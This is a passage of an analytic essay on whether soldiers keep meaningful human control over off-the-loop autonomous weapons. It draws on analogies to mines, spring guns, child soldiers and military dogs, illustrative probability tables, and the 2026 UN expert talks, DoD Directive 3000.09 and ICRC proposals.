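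So Wood has at least one accepted weapon that makes selections with no human involved. But the mine stays where the soldier put it, and the tank has to come to it. A soldier who mines a track can find out who uses that track, whereas nobody can study every spot in a map square as closely. Crootof mentions a weapon already in service that searches for targets, the Israeli Harpy, which flies around until it identifies an enemy radar and then destroys it. The Harpy is closer to the weapon in D-14 than any mine is, though it searches only for radar transmitters, which farmers are less likely to own than bulldozers.

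Sauer limits his argument to stationary weapons and calls the anti-tank mine a niche case. Wood cites him as a critic who is starting to change his mind, which is fair on target selection, but the two disagree about oversight. For Sauer, meaningful human control includes the operator's ability to retake control at any point while the system is working. The PARM switches itself off after a set period, but nobody can switch it off remotely. Sauer therefore prefers an imagined successor that has a remote switch and would fire only at something that matches a particular Russian tank in weight, appearance, sound and heat. He asks whether even this mine should disable itself if it loses its radio link, because people would then have less control over it.

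### Whether the law on mines and traps supports Wood

Because mines and missiles are considered acceptable, Wood infers that people control them. This inference holds only if a weapon must be under human control to be acceptable. Wood accepts that condition, but another possible explanation is that states tolerate some devices nobody controls, as long as limits on the devices keep the harm small. A century and a half of law on mines and traps gives some evidence about which explanation is right.

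In 1907, states agreed at The Hague on a convention about sea mines that explode on contact. Article 1, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, forbids laying unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The drafters evidently thought that someone could lose control of a drifting mine even when it was working as its makers intended. This counts against Wood's view that delay and distance do not end control by themselves.

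The convention is less strict about anchored mines. A navy may lay them and leave, provided they become harmless as soon as they break loose. Under Article 3, a state that stops watching its anchored mines must warn shipping about the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. Torpedoes must become harmless if they miss their target. Under these rules, a device may work unattended while it stays within the conditions somebody fixed for it, such as a mooring or an aimed run, and must become harmless when it leaves them. Wood could fairly say that this is close to his own position.

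One phrase in a treaty that never defines control is weak evidence. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's history, concludes that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The treaty also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it. The study nevertheless finds that the treaty has influenced customary law on sea mines.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, and by Sauer's count 164 countries prohibited them in 2024. The convention defines these mines as ones that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so the ban does not cover a mine that a watching soldier fires by hand. This suggests that part of the objection is that no human makes a decision at the moment of the explosion. Sauer instead explains the ban as a response to the problem of distinction. In his account, a tripwire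 mine is either on or off, so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and it often goes on harming civilians many years after the war.

The anti-tank mine, which the convention permits, helps to separate these two explanations. Nobody decides at the moment it explodes either, so the lack of a human decision cannot be the whole objection to anti-personnel mines. The two kinds of mine differ in who can set them off. Anybody can catch a tripwire, but few civilians drive anything as heavy as a tank. States seem willing to let a device select its victims if its trigger responds mostly to lawful targets and somebody has decided where to place it. This does not show that they think the person who laid the mine controls it.

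Courts have dealt with a similar device in peacetime, the spring gun, which is a loaded gun that fires when someone walks into a wire. In *Bird v Holbrook*, an English case of 1828, thieves had taken flowers and roots worth £20 from Holbrook's walled garden. He set up a spring gun with wires running to his tulip beds and posted no notice. According to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a nineteen-year-old went in after an escaped pea fowl, and the gun wounded him badly above the knee. The court decided for the young man. Mr Justice Burrough pointed out that Holbrook, had he been there, could not even have taken him into custody, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

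The best-known American case is *Katko v Briney* (1971). The Brineys, an Iowa couple, had wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in an unoccupied farmhouse, and it wounded a man who had broken in to steal old bottles and jars. The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the damages against them. Their gun shot the sort of intruder they had set it for, unlike Holbrook's, which shot a harmless visitor. The owners lost in both cases, so the courts cannot have been objecting only to the gun's inability to tell people apart.

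Neither court treated the gun as outside its owner's control. Burrough's rule treats Holbrook much as if he had pulled the trigger himself, and Wood could say the same of a soldier who lays a mine. But the rule also sets a standard that the weapon in D-14 might not meet, because the test is what the user could lawfully have done in person. A soldier standing in D-14 would see that the vehicle was a bulldozer and hold fire. The comparison is inexact because the law of armed conflict allows some incidental harm to civilians, and a gardener has no such allowance. Even so, Burrough's test is useful for any device that works in its user's absence.

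English legislation also limits such devices. An Act of 1861, still in use, makes it a crime to set a spring gun, a man-trap or a similar "engine" with intent to kill or seriously injure. In a 2008 appeal judgment on The National Archives website, the judges review the conviction of a man whose home-made device a jury had found to be such an engine. The Act makes an exception for a device set inside a dwelling house, between sunset and sunrise, to protect the house. Parliament apparently thought that a person inside at that hour was much more likely to be a burglar than a harmless trespasser.

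These laws fit neither explanation neatly. Judges treated the gun's owner as the person who fired it, which is consistent with Wood's view. Legislators restricted devices by time, place and trigger because nobody would be there to notice if the victim was the wrong one, and the 1907 drafters described one such situation as a loss of control. Wood can reply that setting these limits is a way of controlling the device. If so, the disagreement is partly about the word "control". The remaining question is whether the limits on a particular device are good enough, which cannot be settled by showing that the device is legal.

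### Crootof's case against the usual comparisons

Crootof, a legal scholar, thinks that none of the familiar comparisons is adequate. She asks which body of law should govern autonomous weapons, a question people tend to settle by their choice of comparison before anyone has argued for an answer. The law on weapons is about design and treats a weapon as lawful or unlawful in itself, while the law on combatants tries to shape behaviour through training and punishment.

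Crootof uses the principle of distinction to show how much depends on whether we compare an autonomous system with a weapon or a combatant. A weapon satisfies the principle if someone can use it in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. A combatant has to make the distinction himself, and Crootof thought in 2018 that no machine could. A commander may therefore deploy an autonomous weapon if it is held to the standard for weapons, but not if it is held to the standard for combatants.

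Both sides of the debate over banning autonomous weapons compare them to soldiers or to ordinary weapons, whichever suits their argument. Campaigners for a ban treat them as soldiers when they complain that machines have no mercy, and as weapons when they point out that states have successfully banned weapons before. Opponents of a ban treat them as weapons when they argue that a commander can use them lawfully, and as soldiers when they argue that machines never get tired or want revenge. Crootof admits that she switched between the two comparisons in her own earlier work.

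She has a separate complaint about each comparison:

- **Weapon:** This understates how far the system acts independently. Lawyers who review a new weapon assume that it will stay as it was when they tested it. They have no accepted method for one whose behaviour depends heavily on its surroundings, and no precedent at all for one that goes on learning in the field.
- **Combatant:** This overstates the system's independence. Training for soldiers relies on common sense and on the basic morality people acquire by growing up in a society. Punishment works only on someone it can deter.
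- **Child soldier:** Children and autonomous weapons both act unpredictably, and neither can have the guilty mind that a war crime requires. But states ban child soldiers in order to protect children from war, and a machine needs no such protection.
- **Animal:** Crootof considers this the best of the four in many ways. An army dog acts independently and cannot learn the law of war, and armies deal with this by training it thoroughly and using it sparingly. But there is almost no law on animals in combat to borrow. The one reference in the treaties on armed conflict concerns booby-traps attached to animals or their carcasses.

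Crootof adds that people, children and animals keep some independence whatever anyone does to them. But engineers can rewrite a weapon's program, and its operators can switch it to a mode in which a human has to approve each target. A hacker may take it over completely. She also objects that all four comparisons bring to mind a single body, when an autonomous weapon may be malware or a network of sensors and drones. She concludes that states need new rules to supplement the old ones.

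Only some of these complaints bear on whether the soldier controls the weapon in D-14. The shortage of animal law is a problem for a lawyer looking for rules to borrow, but it doesn't affect whether a handler controls her dog. Nor can we learn how well an officer controls a child from the reason for banning child soldiers. Crootof's remarks about independence and reprogramming are relevant to control. Independent behaviour reduces the user's control, while the ability to rewrite the program gives the engineers a kind of control that no dog trainer has, though it is little help to the soldier once the weapon is on its way.

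Wood can answer the complaint about weapons because he rules out systems that learn in the field, which are the hardest case. Crootof herself says that the autonomous weapons of 2018 behaved largely predictably, because their operators either kept them in semi-autonomous modes or used them in stable surroundings. One of her examples is the South Korean sentry robot SGR-A1, which reportedly has a fully autonomous setting but, according to South Korea, works only with a human operator and only in the demilitarised zone, where little changes. This supports a limited version of Wood's claim, in which control depends on where and how people use the weapon.

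Crootof is also more tolerant of analogy than her title suggests. She accepts that the best comparison can depend on the question. A self-driving lorry may count as a vehicle when we ask whether the speed limit applies to it, and as a driver or employee when we ask who should pay after it hits a car. She objects to people who switch comparisons without giving a reason.

### The child soldier

Robert Sparrow brought the child soldier into this debate in *Killer Robots* (2007), while discussing who can be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Child soldiers act so independently that the officer who sent them does not really control them, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility for their actions. Sparrow thought that autonomous weapons could likewise become too independent for anyone to control before they were developed enough to take the blame.

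Sparrow's comparison assumes that a weapon could be independent in the way a child is. A child may understand an order and still panic, disobey or run away. Wood denies that machines have this kind of independence. He may be right, but by Shepherd's measure this matters less than he suggests. An officer whose orders produce the intended result half the time has a success rate of 0.5, whether the failures come from a frightened child or from faulty software. The comparison then leaves only a question about reliability, which tests can answer for a particular weapon.

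Crootof replies that child soldiers leave no gap in accountability. Using them is itself a war crime, so a commander who does so is already liable, and she argues that he should also be liable for their unlawful acts. This is a good answer about blame, but it does not show that the commander controlled the children. He would be liable for their acts because he should never have sent them, and no comparable ban exists for autonomous weapons.

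### The dog handler

Dogs are a more hopeful comparison for Wood, because many people think that a good handler controls her dog. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a training card for people who develop AI for the British Ministry of Defence, uses a police dog as an example. The card draws on the philosopher Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022). If something unexpected makes a well-trained dog behave out of character, the handler has not necessarily done anything wrong. If she could have predicted the disturbance, or if someone trained the dog badly or mistreated it, she may be entirely responsible. The card concludes that the same reasoning applies when there is a device between a person and a result.

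The comparison with a dog handler has strengths. A handler cannot inspect her dog's brain and does not need to, because she has watched the dog work in many different places. The users of an autonomous weapon could also base their confidence on a record of its performance. Crootof notes that Heather Roff and David Danks have considered giving military units special liaisons for autonomous weapons, modelled on animal handlers.

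But the card's example concerns blame more than control. When a dog bolts after an unexpected noise, we would naturally say that the handler lost control of it through no fault of her own. Dennett's definition, which the card quotes with approval, supports this, because at that moment she cannot put the dog into the state she wants.

A handler also usually works close to her dog and can call it back. She is therefore on the loop, so the comparison is of little use for a weapon that nobody can recall.

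Another danger is that a dog learns something other than what its trainers intended. In the Second World War, Soviet soldiers trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. According to Crootof, they practised on their own tanks, which had diesel engines, while the German tanks ran on petrol. On the battlefield the dogs looked for the tanks that smelled familiar, which were Soviet. The trainers wanted the dogs to seek out enemy tanks, but the dogs appear to have learned something closer to seeking out the smell of diesel. Nobody could have discovered this from the training results, because both rules produce the same behaviour when every tank smells of diesel.

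Software that learns from examples can go wrong in the same way, which is why the last column of the table matters. A shell or a simple mine has no hidden rule for its user to misunderstand. The user of a trained system can predict its behaviour only as far as the tests match the conditions where it is used. A training fault in software can also affect more weapons than one in a dog, because an army may install the same faulty program in a thousand of them.

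### A rule for choosing

None of these comparisons fits well enough to use alone. Analysts should use several, and record where each one fails and whether control depends on the missing feature. They should settle the question before choosing comparisons, because a comparison that is good for deciding who pays may be poor for deciding who is in control. Anyone defending a system should include at least one comparison that is unfavourable to it.

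The record for the weapon in D-14 might include four comparisons. Artillery shows that people can use a weapon responsibly without being able to recall it, although a gun crew chooses where to aim. Armies also accept the anti-tank mine, which selects its own victim but stays in one place. A handler can manage a dog that moves about and responds to what it finds, but the dog usually comes when called. The spring gun raises Burrough's question of what the soldier could have done in person.

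People accept that a shell cannot be recalled, that nobody picks the vehicle that drives over a mine, and that a dog roams freely, but in each case something makes up for the control the human has given up. These cases therefore do not show that a weapon with all three features is acceptable. The soldier in D-14 has not chosen the spot, cannot keep the weapon in one place and cannot call it back. The soldier instead has the edge of the map square, the time of the mission and a description of the target, and these limits would have to make up for the missing control.

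## Setting limits before the system is released

Wood thinks that such limits can give the soldier control of the weapon in D-14, even though nobody can steer it or call it back. His argument, published online in November 2025, concerns a weapon's outcome set, which is all the results it could bring about in a given deployment. An anti-tank weapon released without limits might strike any vehicle within its range until its power runs out. Each choice the user makes beforehand removes some of these results, and good choices leave only results close to what the user wanted.

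On this account, a competent user doesn't need to supervise the mission because he foresees and narrows the possible results before release. Wood accepts that the weapon may be "utterly outside of human control" during a deployment, but he thinks the user exercises control through the earlier decisions, much as one might say the soldier controlled her throw but not the grenade's flight. How good this control is depends on what each kind of limit can achieve.

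### Hardware, place and time

The most basic limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Wood adds that a weapon without a visible-light camera cannot discriminate by race. An engineer can also program a weapon to switch itself off an hour after launch, which it will do unless it malfunctions.

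Limits on payload and range are dependable because they hold however badly the software performs, but they are imprecise. A weapon with a range of five miles can still strike anywhere in an area of nearly 80 square miles, and the size of its warhead does not affect whether it hits a tank or a bulldozer. The camera example is weaker than it looks, since a weapon that cannot detect skin colour will still kill mainly members of one ethnic group if someone sends it to the district where they live.

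The user then chooses where and when the weapon will work. Wood calls limits on place and time the most basic operational constraints, and thinks responsible use requires both to be narrow. His anti-tank weapon uses millimetre-wave radar, microphones and ground-vibration sensors to check whether an object has a tank's profile and a powerful engine. It can distinguish tanks from cars, but not from heavy farm or construction machinery. The user can therefore keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night, when enemy tanks may still be out but farmers are very unlikely to be using their vehicles.

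Wood points out that soldiers already work this way with grenades. A grenade cannot distinguish between people, so the soldier has to decide in advance whether she may use one in a particular building. With the anti-tank weapon, too, the user's knowledge of the place makes up for what the device cannot detect.

The user's knowledge of when farmers work can be wrong or out of date. Farmers sometimes harvest through the night when rain is coming, and people in a war zone may move heavy equipment after dark because they are afraid to do so by day. Limiting the system to night-time protects farmers only if the user is right about their hours, while a limit on range works whether or not the user is well informed.

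### Targeting parameters, sensors and lists

The user can set the features, thresholds and lists the weapon uses to pick targets within the chosen place and time. Wood wants the user to choose these targeting parameters together with the operational constraints, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Where heavy civilian machinery is unlikely, it may be enough for the weapon to engage anything loud, heavy and roughly the right shape, but using the same parameters beside a construction site would be reckless.

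One of the parameters is a confidence threshold. Recognition software typically scores each object by how closely it resembles a target, and the weapon engages only objects that score above the threshold. If the user raises the threshold, the weapon engages fewer bulldozers but also fewer tanks. No threshold can exclude a bulldozer that scores as highly as a tank without also excluding the tank.

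Wood, drawing on Sauer, expects identification to become more reliable when a weapon combines different kinds of sensor. Several programs can examine the same object, and each can block an attack if it fails to confirm the target. He would also let users switch sensors on and off to suit the surroundings. Tanks may hardly shake soft ground, so a weapon that requires every sensor to agree might not attack them at all. Turning off the vibration sensor solves this, but it also removes one of the checks that might have stopped the weapon from attacking a bulldozer. Where military and civilian vehicles mix, Wood would add a visual sensor, provided the user has allowed for fog, cloud and smoke.

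Users can also load lists of identifiers into the weapon. Wood suggests requiring the weapon to find particular markings before it selects a target, or giving it a no-strike list of markings and other identifiers that it must avoid. A weapon that has to find an enemy marking leaves an unknown vehicle alone, whereas one with only a no-strike list may attack anything that isn't on the list and meets the other parameters. It is fairly easy to put a hospital on a no-strike list, but a bulldozer that a farmer hired last week probably won't be on it. Markings protect people only if the weapon's sensors can read them, and radar generally cannot read a painted emblem.

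### The policy loop and the firing loop

Wood ties these measures together with a distinction that Sean Welsh, who writes on robot ethics, proposed in 2016. Welsh's *policy loop* is "the definition of the policy rules that the autonomous weapon mechanically follows". His *firing loop* is the execution of those rules when the weapon fires. In Wood's thermostat example, setting the dial to 72 degrees corresponds to the policy loop, and the boiler starting at 10:14 corresponds to the firing loop.

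The soldier in D-14 is outside the firing loop from the moment of release, since the weapon will strike without anyone's approval. But people set the map square, the hours and the description of a target, so they were in the policy loop. Wood thinks meaningful human control depends on the policy loop. For support, he quotes Heather Roff, a well-known critic of autonomous weapons, who wrote in 2024 that the concept was about "processes and rules created, instituted, and governed by humans" and had never been about direct physical control.

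Wood's conclusion does not follow from Roff's words, because humans can create a rule that requires a human to approve each attack. But both agree that pulling the trigger is not the essence of control.

The distinction also does not specify which humans are in the policy loop. An engineer may fix the sensors and the recognition software, a headquarters may compile the no-strike list, a commander may choose the square, and a soldier may only launch the weapon. Wood acknowledges that control over weapons has always been complex and sometimes distributed in this way. But his test requires a user who can foresee the results. A soldier who has set one of the rules may not know the others. For the test to mean much, somebody has to understand how all the rules will work together on the mission.

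The policy loop is also slow. A thermostat measures the room and adjusts all day, but a rule about where bulldozers are likely to be changes only when a person reviews it. After an hour-long mission, officers can study the results and revise the rules before the next one. During a week-long mission, however, the weapon may keep applying a description of D-14 that has been wrong since the second day.

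### The anti-tank weapon in figures

Some invented figures show how much prior limits can achieve. Suppose that when the weapon comes across a tank, it engages it with probability 0.9, and when it comes across a bulldozer, it engages that with probability 0.6. By day there are ten of each in D-14, and the weapon encounters every vehicle once. The expected numbers are:

tanks engaged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

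bulldozers engaged = 10 × 0.6 = 6

So 6 of 15 engagements, or 40 per cent, are wrong. If the soldier waits until night, when the ten tanks are still there but only one bulldozer is working, the weapon engages 0.6 bulldozers on average instead of 6. About 6 per cent of its engagements are then wrong, even though it is no better at recognising targets.

Next, the army adds another sensor, perhaps a thermal camera, and programs the weapon to attack only if both this sensor and the original ones identify the target as a tank. The new sensor correctly identifies 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 10 per cent of bulldozers for tanks. If its errors are independent of the original sensors' errors, we can multiply the probabilities. The weapon then attacks 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 tanks and 1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 bulldozers, so about 0.7 per cent of its attacks are on bulldozers.

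The errors may well not be independent. A bulldozer that resembles a tank in one respect may resemble it in others, because both are large, heavy and hot from a big engine. If the new sensor accepts as tanks half of the bulldozers that the original sensors accepted, the expected number of bulldozers engaged is 0.3, and about 3.6 per cent of engagements are wrong.

| Deployment | Tanks and bulldozers present | Expected tanks engaged | Expected bulldozers engaged | Wrong share |
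|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, original sensors | 10 and 10 | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Night, original sensors | 10 and 1 | 9 | 0.6 | About 6% |
| Night, second sensor with independent errors | 10 and 1 | 8.1 | 0.06 | About 0.7% |
| Night, second sensor that passes half the bulldozers that fooled the first | 10 and 1 | 8.1 | 0.3 | About 3.6% |

In the worst case, the second sensor passes every bulldozer that the original sensors misidentified as a tank. The share of bulldozers among the vehicles it passes then rises slightly to 6.9 per cent, because it rejects some tanks but no bulldozers. Testing each sensor on its own would not reveal this. Whoever approves the weapon needs to know how the sensors perform together on the same vehicles.

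These figures largely support Wood. A soldier who picks the right hour and insists on a second sensor can reduce the expected number of bulldozers hit from six to well under one, even if they can't intervene after release. By Shepherd's measure, which is how often the result matches the plan, this is a gain in control over the harm to civilians.

But the soldier controls how often errors happen, not which object the weapon hits. If the single bulldozer is working that night and the sensors mistake it for a tank, his limits will not stop the weapon from hitting it. He has made the mistake less likely, but he has not made any decision about that bulldozer or its driver.

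The gain also depends on knowing which vehicles are in the area. Suppose a road crew has ten bulldozers out that night without the soldier knowing. With the original sensors, the chance that a strike hits a bulldozer is back at 40 per cent, although he followed the same procedure and still believes it is 6. If the tanks have withdrawn and one bulldozer remains, any strike will be a mistake. He could not detect either situation from the weapon's settings.

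The percentage of wrong engagements can mislead even when the soldier's information is good. With 100 tanks and ten bulldozers in the square, a weapon with the original sensors would hit 90 tanks and six bulldozers. About 6 per cent of its engagements would be wrong, the same as on the quiet night, when it would hit fewer than one bulldozer. A commander should therefore ask for the expected number of civilian objects struck as well as the percentage.

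If the weapon carries four warheads and comes upon the vehicles by day in random order, it will hit about 1.6 bulldozers instead of 6, because it runs out of warheads sooner. Each strike is still about 40 per cent likely to be wrong.

### Control over individual attacks

People who demand human control over individual attacks want a judgement about the particular vehicle, which prior limits cannot provide. Article 36 made this demand in 2013. In a 2016 passage that Wood quotes, Human Rights Watch wrote that humans should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

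A person who examined each vehicle before the weapon fired would partly serve as another sensor. If she rejected 95 per cent of the bulldozers that the weapon was about to engage, the number engaged by day would fall from six to 0.3. She would make errors too, and a good enough machine might make fewer. But she could also respond to facts that nobody had thought to put into the parameters, such as a tank crew climbing out with their hands up, whereas a second sensor would help only with the mistakes its designers expected.

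Wood's objection, that the demand is a ban in disguise, rests on more than anti-missile batteries. Active protection systems, which shield a vehicle by destroying incoming projectiles, also often work with nobody in or on the loop, and some defensive cyber tools can work only without human oversight. Weapons that scatter several warheads raise the same difficulty with simpler technology, because the crew cannot know exactly what will be below when the warheads separate.

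Wood's criticism depends on what counts as an attack. The law of armed conflict allows one attack to include many strikes. On that reading, an officer who plans a night's defence of one base may be controlling an individual attack, or an individual defence, and the demand does not exclude the battery. The criticism is therefore strongest against Human Rights Watch's 2016 wording, under which control over the operation alone is not enough.

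A better reply is to ask why people want individual control, and to require it only where that reason applies. An anti-missile battery stays in one place and fires at fast objects heading towards it, almost none of which are civilian. A person who checked each object would rarely find a mistake and would often be too late. In D-14 she might find six mistakes in an afternoon. One can therefore exempt the battery and still consistently demand individual control over the anti-tank weapon.

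Anyone who exempts the battery because of its location, its targets and the speed of the threat accepts that limits set in advance are sometimes enough, which is much of what Wood set out to show. The two sides still disagree about which limits are good enough for which weapons, and who should bear the burden of proof.

Human Rights Watch has itself moved some way in this direction. Its statement to the UN experts on 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), supported a draft that listed operational restrictions among the components of human control. These restrictions covered scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, which are mostly Wood's own means of control. The organisation still wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but a combination of prohibitions and limits falls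 short of a ban on all off-the-loop weapons.

### Matching the level of control to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, work out a position between Wood and the demand for control over every attack. They reject any rule that imposes one amount of human control on all weapons. Instead, they use a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which in outline runs from the most control to the least:

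1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a human supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets to carry out goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

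Humans are in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4 and off the loop at level 5, where the weapon in D-14 belongs. If-then rules connect the scale to actual weapons. The "if" part describes the weapon and its use, including what it attacks, where, and how it operates, and the "then" part gives the required level of control. One rule might be that if a system intercepts only incoming missiles around a military base, then level 4 is enough. Another might be that if a system searches for vehicles in an area where civilians live, then a human must approve each target.

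According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the rules must preserve three roles for people. As a "fail-safe actor", a human keeps a malfunction or misjudgement by the machine from becoming an unlawful attack. As an "accountability attractor", a human can be held legally responsible for what happens. As a "moral agency enactor", a human ensures that moral agents make the decisions that affect the lives of others. Limits set before release might secure accountability if the records show who set them. They do less for the fail-safe role, because people often discover a malfunction only after release.

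By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini require one of the higher levels of control. States may agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, but only if they find by consensus that less control still preserves all three roles. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a weapon off the loop, because it is uncertain how the weapon will behave. Even if we know a machine's program, its behavior also depends on its surroundings, and urban fighting is especially unpredictable.

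Amoroso and Tamburrini's example of the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon, is a good test of Wood's method. A recent version can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar. Its user has set a place, a time limit and a narrow description of the target, as Wood recommends. Amoroso and Tamburrini still find it troubling, because it is poor at distinguishing objects and because civilians may come into view long after launch. They consider Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which defend against incoming projectiles, much less problematic. Wood could accept all of this and say that nine hours is too long. If so, a user who sets every kind of limit on Wood's list may still set them too loosely. Somebody has to say how narrow each limit must be, and Wood gives no figures.

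The compromise is weakest in its procedure for exceptions. Under a rule of consensus, a single state can block an exception for a rival's air defences, which would then have to meet the stricter default. Wood's charge would then apply again, in a milder form. Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that no state has challenged the autonomy of systems like Iron Dome in international forums, which suggests that states would easily agree on exceptions for them. Agreement on a weapon like the one in D-14 would be much harder, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably regard that as a merit of the procedure.

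### What official texts require

Official texts combine prior limits with other safeguards, in different proportions. The main US text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require them to do so at the moment of each strike.

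The directive sets limits of time and place, much as Wood does. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Exemptions from this approval include certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so American policy already treats anti-missile defences as a special case.

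The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limits on what autonomous weapons may attack. It would ban weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people, and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These objects are unlikely to become civilian between the planning of an attack and the strike, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the afternoon.

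This rule addresses one weakness of prior limits, that the user's information goes out of date. The mission in D-14 would comply with it, since the soldier intends to destroy armoured vehicles. But the rule governs the user's intended target, so it doesn't prevent an attack on a bulldozer misidentified as a tank. To address such errors, the ICRC relied on other parts of the experts' draft, which required developers to test weapons in realistic and varied surroundings and to make their selection of targets adequately predictable and reliable.

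The UN expert group revised its requirements several times. According to the ICRC, the working text of December 2025 still included a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the draft of July 2026 did not. Paragraph 36 of that draft covered human judgement and control. Besides the operational restrictions, Human Rights Watch lists three components: oversight by a responsible chain of command, assurance that only a human can change the targets and mission parameters, and an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

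The last component would be a problem for the weapon in D-14, because nobody can call it back. A timer that switches the weapon off after an hour might be enough on a lenient reading, but it would not be on a strict one, because a timer cannot respond to new information, such as a report that a road crew has just arrived.

The final report requires "control and human judgment", the phrase the group's chair used when he presented it, according to the UN transcript. Human Rights Watch had asked the experts to apply "human" to both nouns. In the chair's phrase, "human" modifies only "judgment", so someone could argue that the control may be partly automatic.

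Negotiators dropped other safeguards in the last days of the talks. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, and the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. According to the chair's description in the UN transcript, the text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

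The deletions matter more to Wood's argument than to most. A soldier can work out the risk in D-14 only if someone has measured how often the weapon engages tanks and bulldozers under similar conditions. He can understand that it sometimes confuses the two without knowing whether it does so six times in ten or once in a hundred. The report keeps a provision on legal reviews, and a careful reviewer would ask for such figures, but an explicit reliability requirement would have made it harder to avoid producing them.

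On the last day, the chair also put on record what the experts meant by "specific group of targets" in their description of autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it means a group that the personnel behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets is different if the system determines which members to attack, and a weapon can still fit the description when personnel have named such a class. "The six tanks that our scouts saw by the bridge" would be a group in this sense. "Every armoured vehicle in D-14" looks more like a class, however small the soldier makes the square.

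Türkiye's delegate then interpreted the control provisions much as Wood does. According to the same United Nations transcript, she said that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". She also said that the references to control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use and create no new legal standard. This was one state's reading of a non-binding text. Under that reading, the soldier's mission could count as controlled if a human had authorised the square, the hours and the type of vehicle. The reading sets no maximum size for the square and no minimum standard for telling a tank from a bulldozer.

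## What the system selects without human input

In D-14, the weapon determines whatever the mission's limits leave open, however carefully people set those limits. How much this matters depends on what the weapon determines. People generally don't mind a thermostat determining when the boiler starts, but many would mind if it determined who could enter the building.

A human can leave the system to select at least five things: the moment, the particular member of a class, what counts as a member, the means, and the rule that the system follows. They are listed in this order only for convenience. One system may make several of these selections at once, and the later ones are not always more dangerous.

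Once released, an off-the-loop system fails Dennett's and Frankfurt's tests for controlling a tool, whatever it selects, because nobody can redirect it or step in. The results of the other three tests depend on what kind of selection the system makes.

| What the human left open | Everyday example | Guidance control | Repeatable success | Knowledge of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moment | When a thermostat starts the boiler | Holds | Holds, and may improve | Holds |
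| Which member of a named class | Which fish a net catches | Holds for the class | Holds if any member will do | Holds |
| What counts as a member | Which emails a trained spam filter blocks | Disputed | Holds in conditions like those of the tests | Partial, because the user knows the filter's record but not its rule |
| The means and intermediate aims | Which roads a navigation system picks | Disputed | Holds for the final aim, less clearly for the way there | Partial, because the user does not know the steps |
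| The rule itself | What a spam filter learns from its user's clicks | Doubtful | Past results may not carry over | Goes out of date |

### The moment and the particular vehicle

The timing of a strike is the easiest of the system's selections to accept. If the weapon strikes at 2.17 in the morning because a tank came within reach then, it has selected the moment much as a thermostat selects when to turn on the heating. The soldier has judged that a strike would be right at any minute of the mission, so he has no reason to prefer 2.17 to 2.40. His judgement fails only if something makes one minute different from another, such as a ceasefire at two o'clock.

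The weapon also selects which vehicles it strikes. The soldier wills the destruction of every armoured vehicle in the square, but may not know that a given tank exists. Wood thinks this is enough for control, because any targeting of an armoured vehicle results from what the soldier willed and accords with it. Similarly, a fisherman chooses a place and a mesh size, and the net catches whichever fish are too big to slip through. Few people would deny that he controls the net, even though he didn't choose the individual fish.

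The wording of the order affects how much the weapon selects. If the soldier wants every armoured vehicle destroyed and the weapon has enough warheads, his order covers each vehicle and the weapon chooses only the sequence. But suppose it has one warhead, never misses and picks at random among ten tanks. By Shepherd's measure, the soldier's control over destroying a tank is 1, while his control over destroying the enemy commander's tank is 0.1.

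The weapon has four warheads for ten tanks, so it has to leave six alone, and the soldier may have no reason to prefer one set of four to another. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons do not always favour a single option, which he says theorists of meaningful human control have hardly discussed. If the tanks are alike in every way that matters, letting the weapon choose does no harm, since a human gunner would also have to pick arbitrarily. The choice is harder when the tanks differ and the reasons still don't settle it. One tank may threaten a whole battalion but stand beside a house, while another stands in an open field and threatens very little. Many people would want a person to make that choice, rather than a weapon that attacks whichever tank is nearer.

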